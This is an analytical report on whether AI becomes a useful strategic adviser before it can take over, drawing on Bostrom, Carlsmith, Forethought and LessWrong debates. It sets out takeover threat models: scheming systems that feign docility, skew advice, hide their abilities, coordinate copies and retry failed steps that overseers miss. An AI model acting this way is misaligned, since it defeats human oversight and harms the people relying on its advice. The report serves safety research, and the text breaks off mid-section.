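# Whether AI can give useful strategic advice before it is capable of taking over

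## What is being asked, and what the two kinds of competence involve

Strategic advice from artificial intelligence consists of recommendations to people, who still decide and act, about which risks to expect, what to do first and how to get others to cooperate. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI care about it for two reasons. Good advice could help AI companies and governments avoid serious mistakes while they develop very powerful systems, but an AI system that set out to take power from people would need much the same skill. The practical question is whether the advice will be good enough to matter before AI systems are able to take over and, if so, what to do in the period between.

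Suppose the leaders of an AI company ask their newest model whether to start training its successor now or wait six months. To answer well, the model has to estimate what the successor will be able to do and how likely the company's safety tests are to catch a dangerous defect in it. It also has to estimate how far behind the nearest rival is, how that rival would react to news of a delay, and whether a government would back one. It then has to use these estimates to make a recommendation, including which safety work would benefit most from the extra months.

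Now suppose that the system's aims conflict with the company's. It can use its estimate of what the safety tests catch to work out what they miss, and its understanding of the rival and the government to work out which parties it could set against each other. It can also use its advice to advance its own aims. If a successor built in a hurry would be easier to shape to those aims, the system can recommend haste and give plausible reasons. The company's leaders might read much the same memo from a system that shared their aims.

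### Terms

*Overseers* are the people who decide how to train, deploy or restrict an AI system, chiefly in AI companies and governments. *Strategic competence* is skill at choosing courses of action under uncertainty, over long periods, while other actors respond. This is harder than planning a delivery route because other actors can change what they do to defeat the plan.

*Takeover-relevant competence* is the combination of skills that would let misaligned AI systems gain lasting power over people against their will, given the defences in place. Stronger defences raise the threshold, so a system that could take over a poorly defended world might fail in a well-defended one. The *advice window* is the period, if there is one, when AI advice is good enough to matter but AI systems cannot yet take over.

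A system is *misaligned* if its aims conflict with what its developers and users intend. The economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) define misalignment more narrowly, as pursuing conflicting goals undetected. This report instead uses a separate term, *scheming*, for pretending to be aligned while covertly pursuing other aims. A system that has learned to tell leaders what they like to hear is misaligned and gives bad advice, but it need not be scheming.

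Even an aligned system may give worse advice than it could. *Elicitation* means getting a system to do a task as well as it can, and it is easiest when developers can score the output and train towards the score. Strategy is mostly *hard-to-check work*, which nobody can quickly judge by a test, a measurement or an agreed expert verdict. If a company waits six months and nothing goes wrong, its leaders still don't know whether waiting was right, because they can't see what would have happened otherwise.

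*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing much of the work of building more capable successors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), places the turning point where a system contributes more to its own improvement than the project running it and the rest of the world combined. In his example, outside effort had been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months. After the turning point, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom offers these figures only as an illustration, and they depend on his assumption that improvement keeps getting easier as the system grows. Still, they show how the advice window could last only a short time even if it covers a wide range of capability.

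*Lead time* is how long the leading developer could slow down before a rival catches up. Bostrom compares six twentieth-century military and space technologies, from the fission bomb to the missile with several independently aimed warheads. He puts the gap between the first country and the second at roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A company with a four-month lead that waits six months would fall behind its rival, unless the rival waits too.

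Finally, *handoff* means letting AI systems make most strategic and research decisions without waiting for people to check them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a full version, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes partial versions, in which a company might hand over only internal decisions, such as research and deployment, or only external ones, such as its relations with governments.

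Advice can turn into handoff without anybody choosing it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares this to a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would learn more from studying the vizier's thinking than the king's. Overseers who approve every recommendation are in the king's position. A commenter on that post adds that an overseer may be confident that an AI system will neither lie nor disobey and still have good reason not to let it decide everything.

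### What overseers want advice on

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, groups the most useful applications by the stage of the problem they help with: identifying the challenges and the strategies that might meet them, coordinating on those strategies, and carrying them out. Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes a similar division in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He wants AI labour to go into evaluating risk, improving safety techniques, and strengthening society's ability to hold back when going ahead would be dangerous.

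The most concrete designs are for anticipating risks. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools. A forecasting tool would turn a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, into several precise ones. For each, it would look up how often comparable things have happened, gather other evidence and produce a probability. It would then explain what the results imply for the original question and warn the user where the precise questions differ from what they had in mind. A scenario tool would identify the main actors in a situation and simulate their decisions step by step, with a "game master" program judging the effects. It would run the simulation hundreds of times and report which choices change the outcome. A third tool would use financial disclosures, past behaviour and other open sources to set out the likely incentives behind any public announcement.

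These tools differ a good deal in how trustworthy they are. Forecasting questions eventually resolve, so developers can score the answers and train on the scores. A scenario set in 2030 can't be scored until 2030, and a coherent story is easy to mistake for an accurate one. Analysis of incentives depends on facts that people may hide, and Forethought concedes that these facts are often best hidden in the cases where the analysis would be most valuable. An AI company deciding about a successor needs all three kinds of help, but forecasting, the easiest to check, is probably the least specific to its problem.

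Advice on what to do first matters because resources are short and the order of events can decide the outcome. Forethought argues that a small speed-up could bring a protective capability into use before the dangerous capability it guards against. Better information security, for example, is worth more before someone steals a powerful model than after. As AI systems do more of the research, the pace of each field will depend increasingly on how computing power is allocated. An adviser that could say which safety project should get the next large allocation would answer one of the most consequential questions a company faces, but its answer would be among the hardest to grade.

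Advice on coordination could help when, for example, two rival companies would each willingly wait six months if the other did too, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could find deals that both sides prefer and design commitments that each side can verify. Forethought adds that AI systems could serve as inspectors. A country that would never admit a rival's arms inspectors might admit an AI system that it could trust not to leak what it saw. Forethought also warns that such tools could help a small clique gain and keep power, and that tools for making credible commitments could be used for extortion as well as peace.

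Practice lags well behind these proposals. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports that between 60% and 69% of the foresight experts surveyed used AI for early research tasks such as summarising data and scanning for new developments. At that level of use, they considered it good at gathering material but incapable of true judgement. However, the survey recorded working habits in 2025, which may trail what the systems can do.

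### The skills side by side

The abilities that would make an AI a useful adviser are also cited as reasons people might lose control of AI. Participants in a policy discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named AI's growing capacity for research, planning and decision-making as one source of that risk. They also thought that definitions of AI tied to benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic danger, and wanted an account based on capabilities instead.

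Bostrom had made a similar choice in 2014. An IQ score for a machine, he argued, would say little about what the machine could achieve in the world, so he listed strategically important tasks instead. A system that excels at one of them has what he calls a cognitive superpower. There are six:

- Intelligence amplification: improving AI systems, including itself.
- Strategizing: planning, forecasting, setting priorities and analysis in pursuit of distant goals, including against intelligent opposition.
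- Social manipulation: modelling and persuading people, to recruit helpers, win over gatekeepers or move states and organisations.
- Hacking: finding and exploiting security flaws, to escape confinement or seize computers, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research: designing advanced technologies, including weapons and surveillance.
- Economic productivity: earning money that can buy influence and hardware.

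*Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom reserves the word "superpower" for abilities well beyond those of the rest of civilisation combined. Even so, his description of strategizing could describe a strategic adviser's job almost unchanged.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a system improves itself first with human help, then mostly by its own work, until it has all six superpowers. It then prepares in secret while acting docile, and moves openly only when secrecy no longer helps. By the time this system plans against people, it already has all the other abilities, which leaves little time when it could give useful strategic advice but not take over. Bostrom does not insist on that order, and thinks it is unclear whether a system could have some of the superpowers for long without the others.

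A later proposal drops the requirement of all-round superiority. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), a post by benwr on the forum LessWrong, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents better than the best groups of people at real-world strategic action. The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They fall into three groups: predicting the world and especially people; social skills such as persuasion, delegation and building coalitions; and planning and gathering resources over years while adjusting to events. Benwr expects existential risk from AI no earlier than when agents match people in these skills, and probably soon after.

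A commenter objected that a brilliant strategist confined to a laptop, with little money, would achieve little. Benwr answered that the definition already covers this because it concerns action in a real situation with real resources, so an agent sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power however well it reasons. That reply makes the concept more exact but takes it further from advice, because a strategically superhuman agent, in benwr's sense, needs the means to act as well as the good strategic reasoning an adviser needs.

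The table draws on both lists and adds the requirements of secrecy and joint action that a takeover would bring.

| Skill | Use in advising | Use in a takeover | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Estimating what a successor will be able to do and when a rival will catch up | Estimating when overseers will notice and whether an attempt would succeed | Full |
| Modelling other actors | Working out what rivals and governments want and how they will react | The same, plus what monitors look for and who might help | Full |
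| Setting priorities | Choosing which safety work comes first | Choosing which access or resource to gain first | Full |
| Explaining reasons | Essential, since people have to judge the advice | Useful for winning human help, though the reasons need not be the real ones | Partial |
| Persuasion | Honest argument and help with negotiation | Recruiting supporters and getting gatekeepers to relax restrictions | Partial |
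| Execution over months | Revising a plan that people carry out | Carrying out and repairing its own plan | Partial |
| Hacking | Needed only for advice on security | Escaping confinement, stealing money and computing power | Slight |
| Coordination among copies | Optional: copies can divide up an analysis in the open | Keeping many copies to one plan without overseers noticing | Slight |
| Gaining resources | None: overseers hold the budget | Acquiring money, computing power and human labour | None |
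| Concealment | None: it spoils the advice | Hiding abilities, aims and preparations | None |

Coordination among copies is easy to underrate. Large human conspiracies fail partly because members have interests of their own and someone talks. Bostrom notes that the parts of an AI system need not have separate preferences, in which case a competitor would find no disgruntled employees to bribe. Whether copies of present-day models would cooperate this reliably is an empirical question.

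Strategic advice and takeover use the same skills in forecasting, modelling others and setting priorities, so anything that improves these skills for one purpose also improves them for the other. How much this matters depends on which takeover skill is scarcest. Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a system designs novel proteins, orders the DNA from commercial laboratories and tricks or pays someone to mix the vials, producing primitive machinery that then builds better machinery. As Bostrom remarks, a human invented this plan, so its strategy is only human-level, though the science it requires is superhuman. If takeovers generally depend on such science, better strategic judgment adds little to the danger.

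Bostrom also gives a contrary argument, that a strong strategist can obtain the skills it lacks. For instance, it might arrange for human programmers to choose to work on making it more intelligent. Benwr similarly argues that a system that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade someone to do it. On this view, lacking the skills in the lower rows of the table gives limited protection. Overseers can still withhold the money and unsupervised contact with people that a system would need to pay or persuade anyone. But developers also train systems in programming, security work and long projects for ordinary commercial reasons, so systems may anyway gain the skills that advice does not require.

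Another commenter on benwr's post suggested that good AI advisers would make people better strategists, so a hostile agent would need to be more capable to take over. Benwr thought this was possible but did not put much hope in it, because most aids that help people would also be available to AI systems. Benwr named biological exceptions, such as brain–computer interfaces. Benwr's argument seems weaker for aids that people can keep to themselves, such as legal powers or physical control of a data centre.

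### Tool AI and its return

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the best-known early proposal for AI that advises instead of acting. It was part of his long critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that wanted to make future AI "Friendly", or safe for humanity. In the part reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he accuses the Institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent.

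Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to take or ignore. In his description, an agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes that action. A tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. Wherever programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can replace the execution with a display. Karnofsky argued that such a program has no overarching want, and so no reason to deceive anyone.

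Karnofsky also expected a generally intelligent tool to help greatly in working out how to build safe agents, perhaps enough to make earlier theory on the subject pointless. The present hope for an advice window comes directly from that expectation. He answered the obvious worries. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting them instead of collecting them itself. If reckless people would build agents anyway to win a race, the remedy was security against them.

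Yudkowsky, then at the Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He wrote that a program that shows you plans sounds simple in English, but not once someone tries to write the mathematics. Karnofsky's design needed a program that could understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without examining every possible one, and explain that plan to a person. Nobody knew how to build any of these four components. The explanation alone is a serious obstacle. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, for example, its full reason is a search through billions of move sequences.

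If the designers respond by scoring the program on how accurate its predictions are once the user has heard them, the program can score well by making self-fulfilling predictions. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost, as predicted. The example is contrived, but strategic forecasts can be self-fulfilling without any malice. A company told that its rival will never agree to wait may rush, which leaves the rival no reason to wait.

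Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally develops towards giving advice. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders in microseconds without human approval, because getting approval isn't worth the time it takes.

Events have favoured Yudkowsky on that last point. Developers now let the same language models that answer questions also run programs, use websites and carry out long tasks. These models also lack the division Karnofsky relied on, between a step that scores actions and another that a programmer can delete. Training gives them both the judgment and the ability to act on it. Tool AI survives only as an arrangement around the system, in which people withhold the means of acting and keep the decision for themselves. This arrangement gives no assurance about the system's aims, and it lasts only as long as people maintain it.

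The idea returned in 2025 and 2026 in that more modest form. Its new advocates mostly propose getting help from the systems that companies are building anyway, during the period when doing so is both useful and safe. Carlsmith calls this range of capability a "sweet spot". Fudenberg and Liang observe that refusing all such help would forfeit whatever gains AI could bring. Forethought urged people in March 2025 to speed up tools for foresight and coordination, and said in *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) that it was "very interested in automating macrostrategy". Macrostrategy here means the study of which large-scale choices matter most for the long-run future. Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) makes the boldest proposal, which is to deliberately make AI systems better strategists. Dai warns that this could backfire if the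 systems are misaligned.

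## How to judge which competence arrives first

An advice window exists only if AI systems become useful strategic advisers before they become able to take over. The fullest discussion of that condition is in the essay where Carlsmith introduces the "sweet spot". He also wants AI systems to strengthen computer security and do alignment research (work on giving AI systems the aims their developers intend), but his reasoning applies to advice with little change.

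### The sweet spot and what lies beyond it

Carlsmith sets two conditions. AI systems must be capable enough to radically improve how people handle the risks of AI, if people can elicit that capability. Given the defences in place, the systems must also have no way to disempower humanity with a non-trivial chance of success. A system can meet the second condition even if it would seize power given the chance.

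The window for useful advice is open while the most capable AI systems can give advice good enough to matter but cannot yet take over. People can raise the level of capability needed for takeover without changing the AI systems, by securing computers, watching for unauthorised AI activity and learning to detect manipulation. AI systems could do much of this work. Carlsmith thinks that in a favourable case they could prove enough software secure to change the general standard of cybersecurity. People could therefore use AI early in the window to extend it.

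The level of capability at which AI becomes useful can differ between tasks. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems might become useful for coordination at a lower level of capability than they would need for alignment research. In that case, two rival companies could get good help negotiating a pause before either could get good help with the alignment research they would do during it.

How long the window lasts depends on the speed of progress as well as the distance between A and T. If systems would take two years to cover that distance at the present pace, they would cover it in six months if AI made research four times faster. Systems that can give good strategic advice can probably also speed up AI research, so progress may accelerate as soon as the window opens, which would shorten it.

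Carlsmith does not think it is clear that people will benefit from a sweet spot, and he describes three ways they might not. There may be no sweet spot, because systems that can help enough can also take over. Progress may carry systems through it too fast for it to matter. Or it may last long enough, but people may be unable to elicit the help. His diagram of the first case shows the two abilities arriving together, but he adds in a footnote that the ability to take over could come first, in which case systems would become dangerous while their advice was still poor.

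The best response depends on which of these is the problem. A slowdown helps if the zone is narrow, and better training and testing of advisers help if elicitation is the obstacle. If T is below A, there is no window to prolong, and people would have to raise T or make progress on alignment without much AI advice.

Carlsmith calls the region beyond T the "spicy zone". People can still use AI systems there, but they are relying on the systems to choose not to take over. The danger is greater if there are many routes to takeover, if the routes are easy, and if a few copies could succeed without much coordination. Carlsmith expects that defences alone will not contain superintelligent systems, so anyone who intends to build them must leave the sweet spot at some point. By then, developers need to know how to shape the systems' motivations.

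This is a reason to save any slowdown for the sweet spot, because extra time before then goes mostly to unaided human work, and extra time afterwards is spent alongside systems that could already take over. Carlsmith presents this as a consideration, not a firm rule. An early slowdown may make a later one easier, because people will have practised coordinating and set up some of what it requires. He also thinks people are right to doubt a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment.

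### Capability is not one quantity

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on Carlsmith's essay that treating capability as a single quantity is an obvious oversimplification, though one he would accept in a toy model. He had more doubts about Carlsmith's "safety range", the highest level of capability that an actor can deploy safely. The term could mean the level a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding, or the level it could deploy safely given how well its staff actually coordinate, which may be far lower. Wentworth thought that no company of more than about ten people had ever done everything right in a new field. He also asked whose range counts, since humanity's survival depends on every developer's.

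Carlsmith replied that an earlier essay in his series had mentioned these complications, including the difference between what an actor can do safely and what it does in practice. He had tried more complicated frameworks and decided that the simple one was worth using despite its drawbacks.

That is a fair defence of a simple model, but the simplification matters a good deal when judging which competence arrives first. A single scale can only show whether A or T is higher. But a system might be better than any person at finding security flaws and worse than a competent diplomat at predicting how a rival government will react. Its usefulness as a strategic adviser depends mostly on judgment, while its ability to take over depends on a combination of skills, in which great strength at hacking might make up for mediocre judgment. So if judgment improves first, there could be a long period when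 AI gives useful strategic advice but cannot take over. If hacking and independent work get far enough ahead of judgment, a system might be able to take over while its strategic advice is still unreliable.

### The case that advice comes first

An AI adviser needs less than an AI system trying to take over, because people supply the means to act on its advice. When a minister acts on an AI system's forecast, the ministry provides the staff, budget and legal authority, and other people cooperate because they accept the minister's right to decide. A system acting against people would have to get all of this by theft, deception or persuasion. People can also make up for faults in the advice, which a commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives as a reason to think AI advisers could widen the sweet spot.

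*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post from the ACS research group, offers a way to describe how long this advantage lasts. It divides AI progress in each field into a human period, when people clearly outperform AI systems, a cyborg period, when teams of people and AI systems outperform either alone, and an AI period, when people contribute next to nothing. One commenter suggests a test based on how best to spend $1,000. All of it should go on human labour in the human period and on AI in the AI period. In the cyborg period the best split includes both, and still would if the price of either rose tenfold.

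The argument from human support applies to the cyborg period. In 2023, the post said that long-term planning in open-ended roles, such as leading a company, was in the human period. It also warned that cyborg periods may be brief and that some fields may skip them. Once AI judgment is much better than human judgment, people may struggle to add anything. The commenter who proposed the budget test imagines a person whose advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, and notes that the other 0.1% may be hard to identify. Human approval would then add little safety, much as the child king's approval adds little to the vizier's decisions.

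A different argument is that anything able to take over must already be able to help. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), expects AI systems that could cause a loss of control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. One reason is that they would eventually have to solve the alignment problem themselves to keep their own successors loyal. So somebody would probably have systems that could do this research for at least a while before any loss of control.

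A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that a million fast-thinking "Stalin-level" systems would probably have a better chance of taking control than of doing alignment research. The reader added that systems working for people may be handicapped by safety restrictions that systems attempting a takeover would not have. Carlsmith conceded that systems at some levels of capability may be able to take over but not do top-level alignment research, though he did not consider this the central case. He also agreed that rogue systems would benefit from shedding their handicaps, but said they would have to escape first.

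Stalin knew nothing about machine learning but was a formidable judge of rivals, loyalties and timing. An AI with those abilities could give shrewd strategic advice even if it were useless at research. Stalin is therefore a poor example of the ability to take over arriving before strategic competence. His case suggests that the two could arrive together, which would also leave no period when AI could give useful strategic advice but not take over.

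#### How many mistakes each can survive

Advice can be useful even if much of it is wrong. Suppose an AI system gives a company ten warnings about its security, and only five are sound. The company can investigate all ten, discard the bad ones and still be much safer. Now suppose a takeover requires ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and any failure ends the attempt. The takeover would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Even at 90% per step, it would succeed only about 35% of the time. So there could be a wide range of reliability in which a system is worth consulting but would probably fail at a takeover.

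This calculation assumes that a system gets only one try at each step. If it can retry each failed step once without anybody noticing, a step with a 90% chance of success fails only when both tries fail. Each step's chance of success then rises to 99%, and all ten succeed 90% of the time. The table adds a middle case, in which overseers notice half of all failed first tries and stop the plan when they do.

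| After a failed try at any step | All ten succeed, at 50% per try | All ten succeed, at 90% per try |
|---|---|---|
| The plan ends | 0.1% | 35% |
| One retry, but overseers notice half of the failures and end the plan | 0.9% | 57% |
| One retry, and nobody notices | 6% | 90% |

How well a takeover's many steps protect against it therefore depends heavily on whether overseers notice failures. A software agent that gets an error message when it tries a forbidden command can try another, unless somebody reads the log. If each try has a 50% chance of success, the system probably fails whatever the overseers do, but at 90% its plan usually works if they miss the failures and usually fails if they notice them.

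Small gains in skill at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long plan. If a system gets one try at each of ten steps, raising its success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing the plan from 11% to 60%. Overseers who see systems fail at long plans may conclude that the danger is distant when a modest improvement would bring it close.

The steps are also unlikely to be independent. If nearly every step depends on the same thing, such as understanding how the monitoring works, a system that succeeds at one step may succeed at all of them, and the whole plan could be almost as likely to succeed as a single step. Many copies of the system could also make separate attempts. If failed attempts had no consequences, a hundred independent attempts at a plan with a 1% chance of success would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But a real takeover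 might need far more than ten steps, and defenders who noticed one step succeed could make the rest harder.

Errors also matter less in some kinds of advice than in others. The security warnings were useful because the company could investigate them. Another commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes asking a language model whether an analysis lacks an important idea. The commenter can usually check an idea the model suggests, but an answer that nothing is missing leaves nothing to check. An adviser that is right half the time is therefore useful for warnings and ideas, but dangerous to rely on when deciding whether to go ahead.

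Relying on such verdicts repeatedly also creates a long chain of steps that must all go right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to establish that the next is not scheming. If each verdict independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right over ten generations is only 35%. A wrong verdict could put a misaligned system into use before anybody finds the error, and there may then be no chance to try again. A company that follows AI verdicts through a series of successors is therefore in a similar position to a system attempting a takeover without retries, because a single error could ruin the plan.

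The case for early advice is therefore strongest for help that people can check or safely ignore. A forecast from a system with a track record, or a proposed deal that both sides can inspect, could be useful long before takeover is possible. A recommendation to train a successor must be much more reliable to be useful, so its A is higher.

### The case that takeover comes first, or no later

Advising and taking over require some of the same judgment. This overlap is the basis of what Carlsmith calls the "dangerous rogue options" objection, which holds that AI systems capable and empowered enough to help much with safety could also disempower humanity, so people would have to make substantial progress on alignment before they could use such systems safely.

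*Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), starts from the premise that important new science, including alignment research, takes sustained effort towards an outcome and runs into varied obstacles that nobody has met before. A system that could overcome such obstacles for its users could presumably also overcome many of those that overseers put in its way.

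This objection is persuasive for an AI system that runs a research programme, with control of computers and months to work. It is less persuasive for a system that reads documents and writes memos, because the objection assumes a system that has power as well as capability. Carlsmith notes that a system's dangerous options depend on how it is used, and that using AI systems in a military role to enforce limits on AI could be unusually dangerous. A system that gives advice has fewer direct options than one put to most other uses, although it can try to influence the people who read its advice.

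Someone can also judge a long-term plan without wanting it to succeed. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubted that systems with only short-term targets could do the whole job of an alignment researcher, which includes making sure that all the pieces fit into a workable plan. Carlsmith answered that a person could assess such a plan "over five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy". A strategic adviser could do the same. But this shows only that the ability to judge long-term plans can exist without long-term ambitions, and developers who train systems to carry out long projects may still produce both at once.

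#### Some skills improve sooner than others

Which skills improve first depends partly on how easy they are to score. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear measure improved. In "normal science", they can test a claim with experiments and mathematics. In "conceptual research", they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Much work on making AI systems more capable is number-go-up work. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. These cover a good deal of what a strategic adviser would do.

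Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute draw a similar contrast between capabilities and alignment research. A capabilities researcher can train a model, measure it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat, but an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a deployed system would do something harmful cannot safely find out by giving it the chance. They report that considerable effort has produced minimal progress in training systems to do tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

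The same difference appears over longer periods. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* observes that developers can ultimately test capabilities against revenue or the output of chip factories, but can judge alignment only with fallible human judgment. They can also recover if an attempt to build a more capable system fails, whereas an alignment failure might be permanent. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on the latter. Carlsmith agrees that this is very possible.

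*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* likewise concludes that automated research will probably speed up capabilities, including dangerous ones such as cyberattack skills, much more than it speeds up alignment research. Safety research has progressed where results are easy to score. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to significantly reduce ten alignment failures. But each agent worked with a fixed set of benchmarks and a scoring metric, and an AI company has no such metric when it decides whether to wait six months.

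Uneven progress can shorten the advice window in two ways. Advances in hacking and coding may bring T closer while strategic judgment lags, and automated capabilities research may then speed up everything else before the advisers are ready. Carlsmith calls this problem "uneven capability arrival". He also worries that AI systems may not be able to automate science in general until late in a period of very rapid AI progress, leaving little time to use them on alignment.

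This argument is weaker for forecasting, because developers can score forecasts without waiting for the future. They can withhold recent events from a model's training data, ask the model to predict them, and compare its answers with what happened. Carlsmith also suggests building simulated societies and testing AI predictions of what will happen in them, or of what a given policy would do. He is generally less worried about evaluating AI work on forecasting and cybersecurity than on conceptual alignment research. The lag may therefore differ by type of advice, with forecasts arriving earlier than advice on priorities.

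Ordinary science may also create demand for better judgment. One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* looked up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. In the commenter's view, one of the papers rested on an unstated mistake about what was being measured, and spotting that takes conceptual thinking. A company that wants to sell AI systems to scientists will have to make them good at it. Carlsmith agreed that the market would push this way, but pointed out that scientists could test the explanation once someone had proposed it. Strategists often can't test their ideas in a comparable way.

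#### What companies have reason to train

Customers can find out within minutes whether a program written by an AI system runs, but they may never learn whether its advice about delaying a product for safety reasons was good. Developers therefore earn more reliable returns from improving an AI system's programming than from improving its judgment about rare and slow decisions. They may also be reluctant to sell, or to hear, well-argued advice to slow down.

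Companies do have some reason to train strategic skill. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter imagines giving an AI system $100,000 and promising to press a reward button if it returns $1 billion. The owner would withdraw the money, then wait a year before pressing the button, using the time to check for crimes and other trickery. If the reward motivates the system and it can plan that far ahead, the owner doesn't need to know how to evaluate a business strategy, because the results in the market show whether it worked.

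Carlsmith argued that such distant rewards make poor training signals because they are few and slow to arrive. The commenter replied that people reached the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings. General planning skill might also carry over to long projects in AI systems.

If the commenter is right, commercial pressure will produce strategic competence, but it could raise the competence needed for takeover faster than the ability to give the advice overseers most need, which would shrink the advice window. A system that turns $100,000 into $1 billion has to gain resources, persuade people, respond to competitors and carry out plans over years. Nearly all of these skills would also help it take over. The same system might advise its owner well about competitors but be little help in judging whether a safety test is adequate.

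#### Careless overseers

A company lowers T if it lets AI systems use its internal accounts without limits, does not track the copies it is running, or ignores failed attempts to break its rules. This moves the company from the top row of the earlier table to the bottom one. T depends on the defences that people maintain in practice, so Wentworth's distinction between what a company could deploy safely and what it can deploy safely given how it actually behaves is important here.

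Carelessness raises A as well. Overseers who examine advice and reject the bad parts can benefit from a mediocre adviser, while those who accept whatever they read need a much better one. Careless overseers may therefore eliminate the window between A and T by raising A and lowering T, even if another company with the same AI model would have a wide window. With several developers, the lowest T matters most for everybody, since a system that gained power through the least careful company would threaten people elsewhere too.

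Careful overseers can also lengthen the period in which AI can give useful strategic advice but cannot yet take over, without waiting for a better model. Reading logs, limiting access and checking recommendations against other evidence all help, but only while people keep doing them.

### Whether alignment has to come first

Some researchers reject any attempt to get help from AI systems whose alignment is uncertain. In *The Compendium*, which argues that the race to build advanced AI is dangerous, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues (2024) write that the strategy of aligning AI in steps "has an ordering error". They argue that people need alignment before they can use AI systems safely and effectively, and so can't count on unaligned systems to provide it. They also complain that the strategy assumes the problem gets solved at some point, but nobody proposes how.

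Carlsmith cites an early 2024 statement that MIRI leaders Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They favoured enhancing human intelligence first, for example by uploading human minds to computers, and leaving alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Carlsmith thinks this plan probably requires a long global pause, because the enhancement would probably take a long time.

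The charge of an ordering error is strong against any plan to have AI systems do alignment research that people cannot evaluate. If nobody can tell whether the research is sound, people have to trust the systems that produced it, when they were trying to find out whether those systems deserve trust. The charge is weaker against the sweet spot, where safety depends on what the systems can do. A misaligned adviser can still point out a security flaw that engineers can confirm, though its claims about its own trustworthiness are worth much less.

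*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the arguments a developer could make for the safety of its systems in a way that fits this distinction. The developer might show that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm. The paper reserves a fourth argument, deference to credible AI advisers, for when AI systems become much more powerful. A developer can consider an adviser's suggestions much earlier, while the case for safety still rests on inability or control.

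Carlsmith also questions whether human effort alone is the easier route. He compares building a safe superintelligence directly with first building AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He argues that building the research systems is no harder, since a safe superintelligence could do the same research. If people can build a safe superintelligence unaided, they can also build the research systems, and then have help with the rest. Critics who think AI labour is useless until people make radical progress on alignment would have to dispute that the research systems are much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Carlsmith grants that people may fail to build them, but thinks it would be very foolish to give up on AI help before seriously trying.

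People also disagree about how much alignment they need and whether they already have it. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a "Bumpers" approach, in which developers might align early general-purpose AI systems well enough by trial and error, without deep breakthroughs or a full understanding of what they are doing. According to the post, this approach largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety, and using the same tests repeatedly will favour systems that pass them for the wrong reasons.

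Some researchers have become more optimistic still. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer itself concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved and that more lie ahead. If the optimists are right, people could go on using AI advice beyond T and it would matter less which competence came first, so the case for finding out the order rests on the possibility that they are wrong.

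### Other orders, and whether people can choose

How much good an AI adviser can do depends both on whether AI systems become able to advise before they can take over and on other changes that will happen at the same time. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three illustrative paths.

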